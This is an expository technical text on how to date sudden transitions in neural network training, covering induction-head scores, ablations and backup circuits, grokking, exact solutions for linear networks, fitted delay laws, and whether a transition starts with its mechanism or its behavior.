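Researchers can measure induction heads in any transformer. Olsson and colleagues found it too hard to analyze the weights of large models directly, so they defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying). The tokens are random so that the network can't predict them from ordinary statistics of language.

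The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of this definition. For a random sequence of L tokens that appears twice in a row, one can write it as

score = (1/L) Σ A(i, i − L + 1),

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives to position j when it processes position i, and the sum runs over the second copy. If the sequence is 7 2 9 4 7 2 9 4, the score at the second 2 counts the attention to the first 9. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens scores about 0.01.

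Real heads can score anywhere between these values, so dating the transition requires a threshold. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, takes the highest score of any head at each checkpoint and dates induction to when that score first crosses 0.5. This rule is simple, but the top-scoring head can change from one checkpoint to the next. Dong also had to compute the scores in 32-bit arithmetic because rounding in a common 16-bit format made them collapse.

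A high prefix-matching score shows only that an induction head is present, and it is incomplete evidence even of that. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that helps with translation in a 13-billion-parameter model. It scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, perhaps because later layers process its output further. A head in the same model that copies text literally scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying.

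The score also doesn't show how the head finds the right token. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post that separates the behavioral definition from the mechanism, says that the heads use many more paths through the network than the standard two-head explanation covers, and that the function of the extra paths is unclear. The score therefore gives a date for an attention pattern, and the mechanism behind that pattern may only partly match the standard explanation.

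### Removing heads

Ablation tests whether a behavior depends on a particular part of the network. Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time and measured how the in-context learning score changed, running more than 50,000 ablations across all their models and checkpoints. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. In these models, the prefix-matching score and ablation therefore support similar dates for the transition.

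"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its largest models because they would have taken too much compute. The paper estimates that the compute for a full set scales with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much. The evidence that the largest models depend on induction heads is therefore mostly correlational.

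An ablation result also depends on the score used. Removing most other heads made in-context learning appear to improve, because the score compares the loss early and late in a text. Some tokens can be predicted both from ordinary language patterns and from the earlier text. When ordinary prediction is damaged, the context contributes more to predicting those tokens, and the gap between early and late loss grows.

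Ablation can also do more than remove information. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of all attention heads in the modular addition network to zero, the loss rose to 24.3 nats, about five times that of a uniform guess. Losing information alone would make the network no worse than guessing, but this network assigned high probability to wrong answers, presumably because the later layers received inputs unlike any in training. A large rise in loss therefore shows that the ablation did damage, but its size does not measure how much the network relied on the ablated part.

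Dong carried out the broadest recent test of whether abilities depend on particular attention heads, using Pythia models of three sizes, from 70 to 410 million parameters. It covered five checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 and seven abilities, including copying, counting and subject-verb agreement. Dong reports 120 combinations of model size, checkpoint and ability, although these numbers multiply to 105. The analysis uses the 32 combinations in which the model had the ability and at least two heads were individually necessary for it. Removing one necessary head left a median of 17 percent of the ability, while removing a random other head left all of it.

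Dong compares this with a partial-credit model, in which each of K parts contributes an equal share and losing one leaves 1 − 1/K of the ability. With two to six parts, 50 to 83 percent would remain. All 32 results fell below the prediction. Dong had also set a stricter criterion in advance, which required that at most 25 percent of the ability remain after losing a part and at least 80 percent after removing a random head. Of the 32 results, 22 met it.

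The 17 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A head counts as necessary only if removing it destroys the ability, so large losses are partly a result of the selection. The reported p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ also treats the 32 results as independent, though some come from the same model and ability at neighboring checkpoints. The comparison with random heads is stronger evidence because it shows that the damage is specific to certain heads, as a dependence criterion requires.

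### Backup circuits

Suppose two heads can each copy text on their own. Removing either one leaves performance at 100 percent, and removing both takes it to zero. A researcher who tested the heads by removing one at a time would conclude that the network depends on neither.

Dong found this pattern in real models. In the smallest Pythia model, shortly after copying appeared, exactly two heads were necessary for it, the previous-token head and the induction head. At the final checkpoints of the models with 410 million and one billion parameters, copying accuracy stayed at 95 percent whichever single head Dong removed. If dependence on a single head were the criterion, copying would seem to form and later vanish, although the models never lost the ability. Dong proposes looking for the circuit's parts shortly after the ability appears, before backups develop. But choosing that checkpoint requires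 first using the model's behavior to date when the ability appeared.

The alternative is to remove heads in groups. The smallest group whose removal destroyed copying grew from one or two heads in small or early models to three in large or late ones. Searching blindly for such groups takes a lot of compute, since a model with 384 heads has about 9.4 million possible groups of three. The prefix-matching score can narrow the search. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing the top-scoring 1 or 3 percent of a model's heads at once reduced performance on in-context learning tasks much more than removing an equal number of random heads.

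A more selective test in the same experiments leaves the heads in place but stops each token from attending to tokens that directly followed similar ones. This disables the induction pattern without disrupting whatever else those heads do, so it comes closer to testing dependence on induction.

### Two solutions to one task

A network can also solve a task with a circuit that nobody was looking for. In one of Dong's experiments, small transformers read sequences in which some tokens equal the sum of the K tokens before them, modulo 64. Dong intended the networks to learn the sum, which needs K earlier tokens. But when two neighboring positions both follow the rule, a shortcut gives the same answer:

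s(t) = 2s(t − 1) − s(t − K − 1).

With K = 3, the sequence 5, 9, 20 continues with 34 and then 63. The intended solution computes 9 + 20 + 34 = 63, and the shortcut computes 2 × 34 − 5 = 63. The shortcut needs only two earlier tokens however large K is.

To find out whether the networks had learned the sum or the shortcut, Dong tested them at positions where the preceding token did not follow the rule. At these positions, the sum still gives the right answer but the shortcut does not. With K = 2, accuracy there was 94 percent of its value elsewhere, so the networks were computing the sum. With K = 3 it was 11 percent, and with K = 4 it was 3 percent, which is no better than chance. Dong had already used the K = 3 runs to estimate how much harder a circuit becomes to learn with each extra part, and withdrew that estimate.

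Dating the K = 3 runs by behavior gives the date when the network learned the shortcut. A mechanistic criterion for the intended circuit might have exposed the mistake, because that circuit attends to the three preceding tokens, which include only one of the two tokens the shortcut needs. The same criterion might also have led someone to conclude that no mechanism produced the ability. Dong now recommends the safer procedure of looking for simpler solutions first, then testing on inputs where they give different answers from the intended one. Grokking experiments already include such a test, because memorized answers fail on withheld pairs.

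### Circuits that memorized answers outweigh

In grokking, the network contains both the memorized solution and the circuit at once, and their logits add. On a withheld pair, the memorized solution has no stored answer, so it acts roughly like noise. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a logit 4 higher than each of the 112 wrong ones, and the memorized solution adds independent, normally distributed noise to every logit.

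| Standard deviation of the noise | Test accuracy | Accuracy of the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 percent | 100 percent |
| 2 | 31 percent | 100 percent |
| 1 | 91 percent | 100 percent |

Test accuracy rises from 13 to 91 percent although the circuit does not change. The transition was over before the first row of the table by the sufficiency criterion, but is still under way at the last row by the removal criterion.

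The real network showed a milder version of this. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy on addition rose earlier than in the full network, so the network could generalize before it cleared away the noise. They write that the circuit forms well before grokking. However, restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and its curve bent where grokking began. The circuit was probably still getting stronger while the memorized part shrank, so there is no single date before the jump in accuracy when it was complete.

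Which claim should set the reference date depends on what the detector is for. A detector meant to warn that an ability is already in the weights, and that a little more training could bring it out, should be scored against the sufficiency date, because the removal date would be too late. The sufficiency date would be too early for a detector meant to predict when users will see the ability, perhaps by thousands of epochs in this network.

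## Dating a transition by an exact solution of the training dynamics

Behavioral and mechanistic criteria date a transition from measurements of a training run. An analytic criterion calculates the date from an exact solution of the training dynamics, so noise and checkpoint spacing don't affect it. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, calls an exact solution for training and test error over time a "gold standard" of understanding deep learning. Such solutions exist for linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between their layers.

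### One mode of a two-layer linear network

A linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so it can only compute a linear function. Its training is still nonlinear, because the effect of each layer's weights depends on the other layers. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training equations and found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, much like those in nonlinear networks.

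Their solution splits the task into modes, which are independent patterns that link inputs to outputs. Each mode trains separately if the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and with equal variance) and the starting weights line up with the modes. For a single mode, let u be its strength in the first layer and v its strength in the second. The network then reproduces the pattern with strength a = uv, and the correct strength is s. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with very small steps, gives

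T du/dt = v(s − uv)

T dv/dt = u(s − uv)

where T is the inverse of the learning rate. Each layer grows in proportion to the other layer's strength, so if both start small, both grow slowly at first. The equations also keep u² − v² constant. Layers that start equal therefore stay equal, which makes u² + v² equal to 2a and leaves one equation:

T da/dt = 2a(s − a).

It follows that ln(a/(s − a)) rises at a constant rate of 2s/T. With a starting strength of a₀, the solution is

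a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) exp(−2st/T)).

This is a logistic curve with time constant k = T/2s. Its midpoint is at (T/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1), and its width from 10 to 90 percent is (T/s) ln 9.

With s = 1, T = 1,000 steps and a₀ = 0.001, the strength has its onset near step 2,355, its midpoint at 3,453 and its completion at 4,552. Other signals from the same mode have different dates, although each is an exact function of a. In the table, the baseline is zero for the strength and the squared weight norm, and the value at step 0 for the other two signals.

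| Signal | Onset | Midpoint | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength a, or squared weight norm 2a | 2,355 | 3,453 | 4,552 |
| Weight norm √(2a) | 1,410 | 2,946 | 4,197 |
| Squared error (s − a)² | 2,005 | 3,014 | 3,840 |

The solution determines every curve exactly, but someone still has to choose which one represents the transition. An alarm at step 3,200 would come 253 steps before the midpoint of the strength and 186 steps after the midpoint of the error. Even squaring the weight norm moves its midpoint by about 500 steps.

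The shape of the curve also depends on the two layers starting at equal values. If one layer starts at 1 and the other at 0, the strength starts at zero but begins to rise immediately, so the network learns the same pattern without a plateau. Onset then comes at step 105, the midpoint at 598 and completion at 1,497.

### Growth from the first step

The plateau in the main example appears because the strength is plotted on a linear scale. While a is small, the equation reduces to exponential growth, and the strength doubles about every 347 steps from the start of training. The rise from 0.001 to 0.002 in the first 347 steps is too small to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. On a logarithmic plot, the same growth is a nearly straight line from step 0 until the strength approaches its target.

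The date of onset therefore depends on the threshold strength that counts as a start. Onset comes at step 2,355 with a threshold of 10 percent and at step 1,156 with a threshold of 1 percent. Each further tenfold reduction would move it about 1,150 steps earlier, until it reaches step 0. Dating onset by the point where growth accelerates fastest, near step 2,795, requires no threshold. But by then the pattern is already at 21 percent of its full strength, and the date would change if the signal were the error instead.

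The midpoint depends on the starting strength but not on a floor. Lowering the starting strength by 10 percent would delay the midpoint by about 53 steps, and halving it would delay the midpoint by about 347 steps. To apply the formula to a real run, a researcher would have to measure the mode's strength in the random initial weights. An average over seeds would give only an approximate date for any one run.

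### Sharp only in a limit

Lowering the starting strength delays the transition without making it any faster.

| Starting strength | Midpoint | Width from 10 to 90 percent | Width as a share of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,453 | 2,197 | 64 percent |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6,908 | 2,197 | 32 percent |
| 10⁻¹² | 13,816 | 2,197 | 16 percent |

As the starting strength goes to zero, the transition becomes sharper relative to the wait before it, but its width in steps does not shrink. If each run's time axis is scaled to put the midpoint at 1, the curve slowly approaches a vertical step. At 90 percent of the midpoint time, the strength is already 33 percent of its final value in the first row and still 6 percent in the last.

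Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is training that moves between saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. In the linear network with several modes, the saddle points include the state with all modes at zero and the state with only the strongest mode learned. When the starting strength is tiny, the network stays near each saddle for a long time before it learns the next mode.

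Suppose a second mode has a target strength of 0.5. With a starting strength of 0.001, it begins to rise at step 4,015, before the first mode finishes at step 4,552. The two stages overlap, so there is no separate plateau that could be dated. With a starting strength of 10⁻⁶, the first mode finishes at step 8,006 and the second begins to rise around step 10,925. It is reasonable to speak of two transitions only in the second case, although the equations and target patterns are the same in both.

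Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that grokking can also have a date that is sharp in a limit. Their limit is different: the initial weights become very large, and the weight decay becomes very small. The initial weights are a fixed set of values multiplied by α, and weight decay λ shrinks their overall size roughly as α exp(−λt). This size falls to about 1 at time

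t = (1/λ) ln α.

While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction can fit the training data. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which can fit the training set and still do badly on new examples. As the size of the weights approaches 1, such tiny changes are no longer enough to fit the data. Weight decay then pushes the network toward solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin with small weights.

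For classification, the theorem covers any fixed c between 0 and 1. At (1 − c) times the date above, the network still gives the same classifications as the fixed-feature model, and by (1 + c) times that date it has left that regime. Both results hold as α goes to infinity while λ shrinks as a power of α. The theorem doesn't specify how large α must be for a given c, or when a finite network switches between the two times.

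The modular addition experiment by Lyu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001. With α = 100, the formula puts the transition at about 23 million steps, and a fraction c of 0.1 gives a window from 20.7 to 25.3 million. With α = 1, the logarithm is zero, so the formula puts the transition at step zero. In the experiment, the network fitted its training data within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after roughly ten times as many. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns large α and smoother networks. But adding a constant 1/λ to the formula, which would make no difference in the limit of large α, would move the predicted date by five million steps here.

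The date also marks a change in which solution training favors, and that change may not improve performance. Lyu and colleagues constructed a task on which the fixed-feature solution generalizes and the later one doesn't. Test accuracy was perfect at first and then dropped suddenly, an effect they call "misgrokking". The theorem dates the switch in both cases, but test data are needed to tell whether the network gained or lost an ability.

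### An accuracy jump without a new mechanism

In a simpler solvable model, the accuracy jumps even though the network keeps learning in the same way. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained one linear map, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, on random inputs. They counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a tolerance ε.

The student's error is a vector, which one can split into components along the directions in which the training inputs vary. If the training inputs have variance νᵢ along direction i, that component shrinks as exp(−2ηνᵢt), where η is the learning rate. It keeps the same decay rate from the first step to the last. The two losses are then approximately

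test loss = average of exp(−4ηνᵢt)

training loss = average of νᵢ exp(−4ηνᵢt).

The network learns slowly along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. Errors in these directions contribute little to the training loss, because νᵢ is small, but they count fully in the test loss. The training loss therefore drops below the tolerance long before the test loss does.

Accuracy at loss L is erf(√(ε/2L)), where erf is the error function and ε is the tolerance. It reaches about 95 percent when L falls to ε/4. According to the loss formulas, a run with nine input dimensions for every ten training examples, a learning rate of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.001 reaches 95 percent training accuracy near step 2,400 and 95 percent test accuracy near step 22,900. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it reaches 95 percent test accuracy near step 38,600, although the training is identical.

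Levi and colleagues also derive a short formula for the delay between the two accuracy dates. With r as the number of input dimensions per training example, it is

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

For r = 0.9, the short formula gives about 56,400 steps, while the loss formulas give about 20,500 at a tolerance of 0.001. The short formula assumes a very small tolerance, and 0.001 is not small enough when r is this close to 1. It correctly shows that the delay grows rapidly as r approaches 1, but its estimate would be a poor reference date for this run.

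By a mechanistic criterion, there would be no transition here, since every component decays at its own constant rate throughout. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artifact of how accuracy is defined. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers or neurons. It likewise interprets Levi and colleagues' result as showing that grokking doesn't require a move from memorization to understanding. The result doesn't apply to every case of grokking. Nanda and colleagues used ablations to identify a circuit that formed during training in a modular addition network. The linear model shows only that a jump in accuracy is not enough evidence that such a circuit has formed.

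The two solvable models also differ on why larger initial weights delay the jump in test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues attribute the delay to the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights. In the linear model, larger initial student weights raise both losses by a constant factor, which has the same effect on accuracy as a stricter tolerance. We can't tell from a delay in a real network which explanation applies.

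The linear model solves the problem of how to treat unfinished runs, which measured dates leave open. If there are more input dimensions than training examples, the training data contain no information about some directions, and part of the test loss never disappears. With 1.5 dimensions per example, a third of the test loss remains, and accuracy at a tolerance of 0.001 stays around 4 percent however long training continues. Any alarm in such a run is known to be false because the transition never happens.

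### Laws calibrated on measured runs

No exact solution exists for the transformers in most grokking experiments. The preprint *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* combines a formula from theory with constants measured in real runs. Its law is

t_grok − t_mem ≈ (1/(2κηλ)) ln(V_mem/V*).

Here t_mem is the first step at which accuracy on the training data reaches 99 percent, and t_grok is the first step at which accuracy on withheld data does. The learning rate is η and the weight decay is λ. V_mem is the squared weight norm at t_mem, and V* is the squared norm at which the network is assumed to generalize. "First passage" is when the squared norm first falls to V*. The logarithm appears because the norm shrinks roughly exponentially, as it does in the theorem by Lyu and colleagues.

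The preprint derives the formula with κ = 1 for plain gradient descent with weight decay, provided that the gradient stays small after memorization. The experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight and violates this condition, so κ had to be measured. It was about 0.25, which means the norm shrank at roughly a quarter of the theoretical rate. A curve that levels off above zero fits the norm slightly better than the pure exponential used in the law.

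The calibration runs, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, gave κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501. In the one-layer transformer, the squared norm at memorization was about 11,800, so the predicted delay is 1,984 × ln(11,800/2,501), or about 3,080 steps. At the same settings, the network memorized its training data around step 200 and generalized around step 3,000. This agreement is not an independent test of the prediction, because the constants come from runs at these settings.

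The law's mean error of 17.7 percent was measured on 26 held-out runs at nine other combinations of learning rate and weight decay, where observed delays varied by a factor of 41. The standard deviation between seeds is about 20 percent of the mean delay. If the delays are roughly normal, predicting the true average delay for each setting would still give a mean error of about 16 percent. The law's error is therefore close to the lowest possible for predictions that don't account for differences between seeds.

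The predicted delay is less accurate for other tasks. Adding runs with different moduli and a network without attention raised the mean error to 23.3 percent over 46 runs. For addition modulo 53, the error was close to 70 percent. A typical norm at memorization for that modulus gives a predicted delay of about 2,100 steps, but the median run generalized at step 8,100. The network generalized at a norm of about 1,200 for this modulus and over 3,300 for modulus 113, so a single value of V* could not fit both.

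The date is also partly behavioral, because the preprint calibrated V* at the 50 percent accuracy crossing. A stricter accuracy level would probably have given a lower V*. With V* = 2,000 instead of 2,501, the predicted delay in the example would be about 440 steps longer. Freezing the norm prevented grokking, which is evidence that the norm matters, but the date is still defined partly by accuracy. The law predicts when training will cross a behavioral threshold, so it can't independently check that threshold.

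Dong calibrated a similar law for induction heads, but it predicts a date defined by a mechanistic measure, the first time the prefix-matching score crosses 0.5. The prediction is based on an earlier signal, how much heads attend to the previous token. Dong fitted the law's constants on five Pythia models and then tested it on other models. The median error varied about threefold, from 4.4 to 13.0 percent, depending on how Dong defined the reference date, including the threshold (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) and the method of interpolating between checkpoints.

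Dong's theory also treats the formation of a circuit as a rare random event. If that is right, even a perfect theory would give only a probability distribution of dates. With an exponential waiting time that averages 5,000 steps, half of the runs would form the circuit by about step 3,470, but 5 percent would still not have formed it by step 15,000. Dong acknowledges that the theory depends on an unproved assumption about the randomness of training. If dates do vary this way, a detector that takes measurements from each run could date the transition more accurately than the best formula, and scoring it against the formula's average date would count correct dates as errors.

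### When an analytic date is useful

The main advantage of an analytic date is that it doesn't depend on any detector. A researcher can calculate when the linear network's strength will reach its midpoint before training starts, save checkpoints as often as needed, and test how a detector responds to a transition whose full course is known. The researcher can also change one property of the transition at a time. For example, lowering the starting strength delays the transition without changing its width, so a detector that also reports a faster transition is wrong.

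This independence is lost if the researcher uses the detector's own signal to define the date. A detector that uses the loss will appear more accurate against the error midpoint at step 3,014 than against the strength midpoint at step 3,453. Both dates are exact, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. Researchers have to choose between them based on the detector's purpose, and they should do so before they see any alarms.

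The more serious objection is that solvable networks leave out much of what makes real transitions hard to detect. The linear solution assumes whitened inputs, equal layers and very small steps, and its single mode follows one smooth curve. Researchers haven't agreed on a solvable model of grokking to replace it. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) lists models that tie grokking to a switch from fixed to learned features, to harmless overfitting, and to a first-order phase transition. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) adds a proof for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Each model dates the transition in its own idealized system, and a researcher with an ordinary transformer can't tell which model, if any, gives the right date for that network.

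Exact solutions are therefore better suited to testing a detector than to dating transitions in real networks. If a detector can't find the midpoint of a noise-free logistic curve, the error can't come from the reference date. A detector that passes this test still has to be tested on networks where the date comes from performance or from a circuit.

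## Disagreement about when a transition begins

In the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, circuit formation begins at epoch 1,400, but test loss drops only after epoch 9,400. A detector that fires at epoch 5,000 is 3,600 epochs late if the transition began with the circuit, and 4,400 epochs early if it began with the drop in test loss. Because the two errors are similar in size, reporting only absolute timing error would hide the difference between a late detection and an early warning.

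The choice of date can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. A detector that fires at epoch 2,000 is 600 epochs from the start of circuit formation and 7,400 from the drop in test loss. For a detector that fires at epoch 9,000, the distances are 7,600 and 400.

The circuit probably started to grow before epoch 1,400. That boundary is where excluded loss starts to rise, which happens only once the network's growing reliance on the key frequencies outweighs the effect of memorization. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this analysis, describes the circuit's components as forming smoothly and before the sharp change in test loss. This supports the order of the two dates, but gradual formation has no exact starting point.

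### One mechanism and several behaviors

Dong compared the dates of mechanisms and behaviors in Pythia and in OLMo, another family of language models with public checkpoints. The induction mechanism is again dated to the step at which the highest prefix-matching score first crosses 0.5. Dong dated each behavior by applying the same rule to a task score, which is how often the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and interpolated between checkpoints on a logarithmic scale. The mechanism came first in all 15 pairs of model and task.

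The text of the paper doesn't list the 15 pairs, and the individual results it reports are less uniform. Exact copying took about 1.27 times as many training steps to reach its threshold as the induction mechanism did. For in-context learning on real text, the ratio was between 0.93 and 0.97, which Dong describes as simultaneous, although taken literally it means the behavior came slightly before the mechanism. If the mechanism reached its threshold at step 1,000, in-context learning would do so between steps 930 and 970, and exact copying at about step 1,270.

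A harder behavior, inferring the right labels from a few examples, appeared at around step 3,900 in the model with 410 million parameters and step 3,800 in the model with one billion, about five times as late as the induction mechanism. A model with 70 million parameters never succeeded in 143,000 steps. How long a mechanism appears before "the behavior" therefore depends on which behavior the researcher tests.

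The order may also depend on the 0.5 threshold, because the two curves can differ in width. On a logistic curve with time constant k, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the date 0.85k steps earlier, and raising it to 0.7 moves the date 0.85k steps later. In the example above, copying lags the mechanism by 270 steps. If the copying curve's time constant were 319 steps longer than the mechanism's, the lag would disappear at 0.3 and double at 0.7. Dong tried both thresholds, but only to check how well an earlier signal predicts the date of induction. Those checks don't show whether the mechanism would still come first in all 15 pairs.

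Some task scores also dipped below chance before rising. If that dip is part of the transition, behavior began to change earlier than any threshold for rising scores can detect. Dong treats the dip as a correlated warning sign whose cause is unproven.

### The previous-token head

Induction normally relies on a previous-token head. Howe tested how closely the date of this head tracks the date of induction in 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. He dated the head to the step at which its score reached 0.10, and induction to the step at which copying met his 2-nat criterion.

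Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head appeared first in every run, by a median of 975 steps, and the rank correlation between the two onset steps was 0.977. Before starting new runs, Howe predicted that induction would follow the head by 825 to 1,125 steps. The prediction held in 19 of 20 new runs. Half of the 20 runs used a wider model and less repetitive text, and the other half used a different artificial language.

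This is good evidence that the head can be used to forecast induction, but weaker evidence that induction begins with it. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, although its median lead was only 50 steps. Some runs may learn everything faster, which would make any two milestones correlate.

Howe's later experiments fit that explanation. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the head and induction 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, some with a modified alarm, the alarm came at a median of 84 percent of the time to induction. The two dates seem to come later by a similar factor when training slows down.

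Lowering the behavioral threshold would not have given the same information. A small improvement in copying came before the sudden jump, but the times of the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

Howe also found the previous-token head without induction in public checkpoints of three model families. The table shows the last checkpoint before copying reached 2 nats and the first one after.

| Model family | Tokens at the earlier checkpoint | Previous-token score | Copy advantage | Tokens at the later checkpoint |
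|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.022 nats | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion |

OLMo is the least convincing case, because 0.71 nats is already a measurable advantage. In OLMo-2 the capability is clearly absent at the earlier checkpoint, but the checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, so the length of the lead is very uncertain. Induction could have followed almost immediately or only after most of those tokens.

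### Syntax in BERT

A similar order appears in BERT, a language model trained to fill in words hidden from a text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with three random seeds and measured how well its attention heads picked out grammatical relations. In "old houses creak", for example, one head might link "old" to "houses". They call this pattern syntactic attention structure. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model prefers a correct sentence to a slightly altered, incorrect one.

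Syntactic attention rose abruptly, and BLiMP accuracy turned upward afterwards. Both changes belong to a steep drop in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Chen and colleagues dated each to the sharpest upward bend in its curve, which is the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the score and Δ a fixed number of steps. On a logistic curve with a small Δ, this bend comes after 21 percent of the rise. What they call an onset is therefore somewhat later than the 10 percent onset. The sharp changes also appeared when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores, so a threshold in the scoring doesn't explain them.

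Chen and colleagues also changed how the network trained, which gives better evidence of causation than comparing when the two onsets occurred. When they penalized attention between grammatically related words throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible and the model did not acquire the more complex grammatical abilities. When they rewarded such attention instead, BLiMP accuracy turned upward before the attention pattern had finished forming, so a partly formed pattern may be enough for accuracy to improve.

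The penalty may have removed more than syntax, since grammatically related words also carry other useful information about each other. The penalized model learned an alternative strategy, and its loss dropped at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between the strength of syntactic attention and grammatical ability across ordinary seeds. The experiment is good evidence that syntactic attention has to develop before the grammatical abilities can, but it doesn't show that the attention is part of those abilities.

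### Early signals that may not show a circuit

Many internal signals change before behavior does, and some of them reveal little about the mechanism. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) studied a Fourier synchronization measure, which counts how many hidden units share the same dominant frequency. According to *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, the first version of Sivasankar's preprint reported that synchronization preceded grokking on modular addition by 500 to 3,000 steps, about 1,700 on average. The current version withdraws the claims that synchronization causes grokking and is its earliest available predictor. It also drops the modular addition analyses, so the 1,700-step figure should not be used as evidence.

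The new experiments show why a lead is weak evidence. Sivasankar trained 180 networks on modular multiplication and related tasks, and 179 of them grokked. All 179 memorized their training data first, and memorization preceded grokking by a wider average margin than any synchronization signal did. An alarm triggered at 99 percent training accuracy would therefore have had a longer average lead while detecting nothing about the general solution. When a network synchronized was also only weakly related to when it grokked, with a rank correlation of 0.18, far below the 0.977 that Howe found for the previous-token head.

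The measured time of synchronization also depends on the order in which the researcher lists the possible answers. For multiplication modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list, counting from zero, so 3 × 2 = 6 becomes 1 + 2 = 3. A network that multiplies by rotation therefore produces simple waves in this order but a scrambled pattern in numerical order. Sivasankar measured the same activations in both orders, using 20 networks for each of three primes.

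| Prime | Average date of synchronization, answers in order of powers | Average date, answers in numerical order |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2,850 steps before grokking | 105 steps after |
| 97 | 1,745 steps before | 789 steps after |
| 113 | 890 steps before | 1,511 steps after |

The averages leave out runs in which the signal never reached the threshold. Changing the order of the list moves the average date by 2,400 to nearly 3,000 steps and turns an early signal into a late one, although the networks are the same. Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold, because untrained networks already score higher when the answers are in order of powers. But when Sivasankar required an equal rise from each starting level, that order still gave the earlier date in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime. So an internal signal can be flat either because nothing has formed or because the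 researcher is measuring it the wrong way.

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) reports another early signal and interprets it cautiously. The network was a recurrent-depth reasoner, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it answers. It learned to follow chains of relations in an artificial world, much like finding the employer of someone's sister. At one point in training, an internal readout of a question's content reached 93.25, while a parsing control reached 88.5. Lam-Muir had set a limit of 89.5 in advance to rule out confounds. Accuracy on new two-step questions was then 0.025, the same as guessing among 40 possible answers.

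Lam-Muir says this result does not show when the network acquired any mechanism. The same caution applies to a second test, which used a linear classifier to predict the correct answer from the network's internal state on questions the network could not yet answer. The classifier was correct 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing and 4.8 percent for a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer. The internal state contained some information about the answer, but a classifier can extract information that the network never uses.

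Lam-Muir could not trace this information back to a first step either, and so reports no date of onset. The classifier could only use questions that the network had not yet answered correctly, and 8.9 percent of them left the sample at each step because the network had learned to answer them. A change in the classifier's accuracy could therefore have come from the network or from the changing mix of questions.

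### Does the transition begin with the mechanism?

The case for the earlier date rests on three premises:

1. The mechanism produces the change in behavior.
2. A change begins when the process that produces it begins.
3. That process begins when the first part of the mechanism forms.

If all three are true, the transition begins when the first part of the mechanism forms, even if behavior is still flat.

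The best-supported premise is that the mechanism produces the behavior. Nanda and colleagues used ablations to show that the trained modular addition network depends on its circuit, and the BERT experiment shows that suppressing an internal structure can prevent a later ability. Signals such as the one in the recurrent-depth reasoner don't yet have this kind of evidence.

The premise that a change begins with the process that produces it is less secure. Warming the water in a kettle causes it to boil, but the water does not begin to boil when someone switches on the kettle. Which of these times someone needs to know depends on whether they want to interrupt the process or make tea. The premise would also push the start of the transition back before the circuit begins to form. A network has to learn usable representations of its inputs before it can build anything from them, so the transition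 would begin with those representations, perhaps near the first step of training.

The third premise is harder to defend when the first part has other uses. A previous-token head is useful even without induction. For example, knowing whether "New" came before "York" helps predict the token after "York". Howe built an artificial language in which the preceding token was informative in this way, and the head formed in all ten runs in which he had made induction impossible. Treating the head's formation as the start of induction would therefore mean that induction began in ten networks that could never acquire it.

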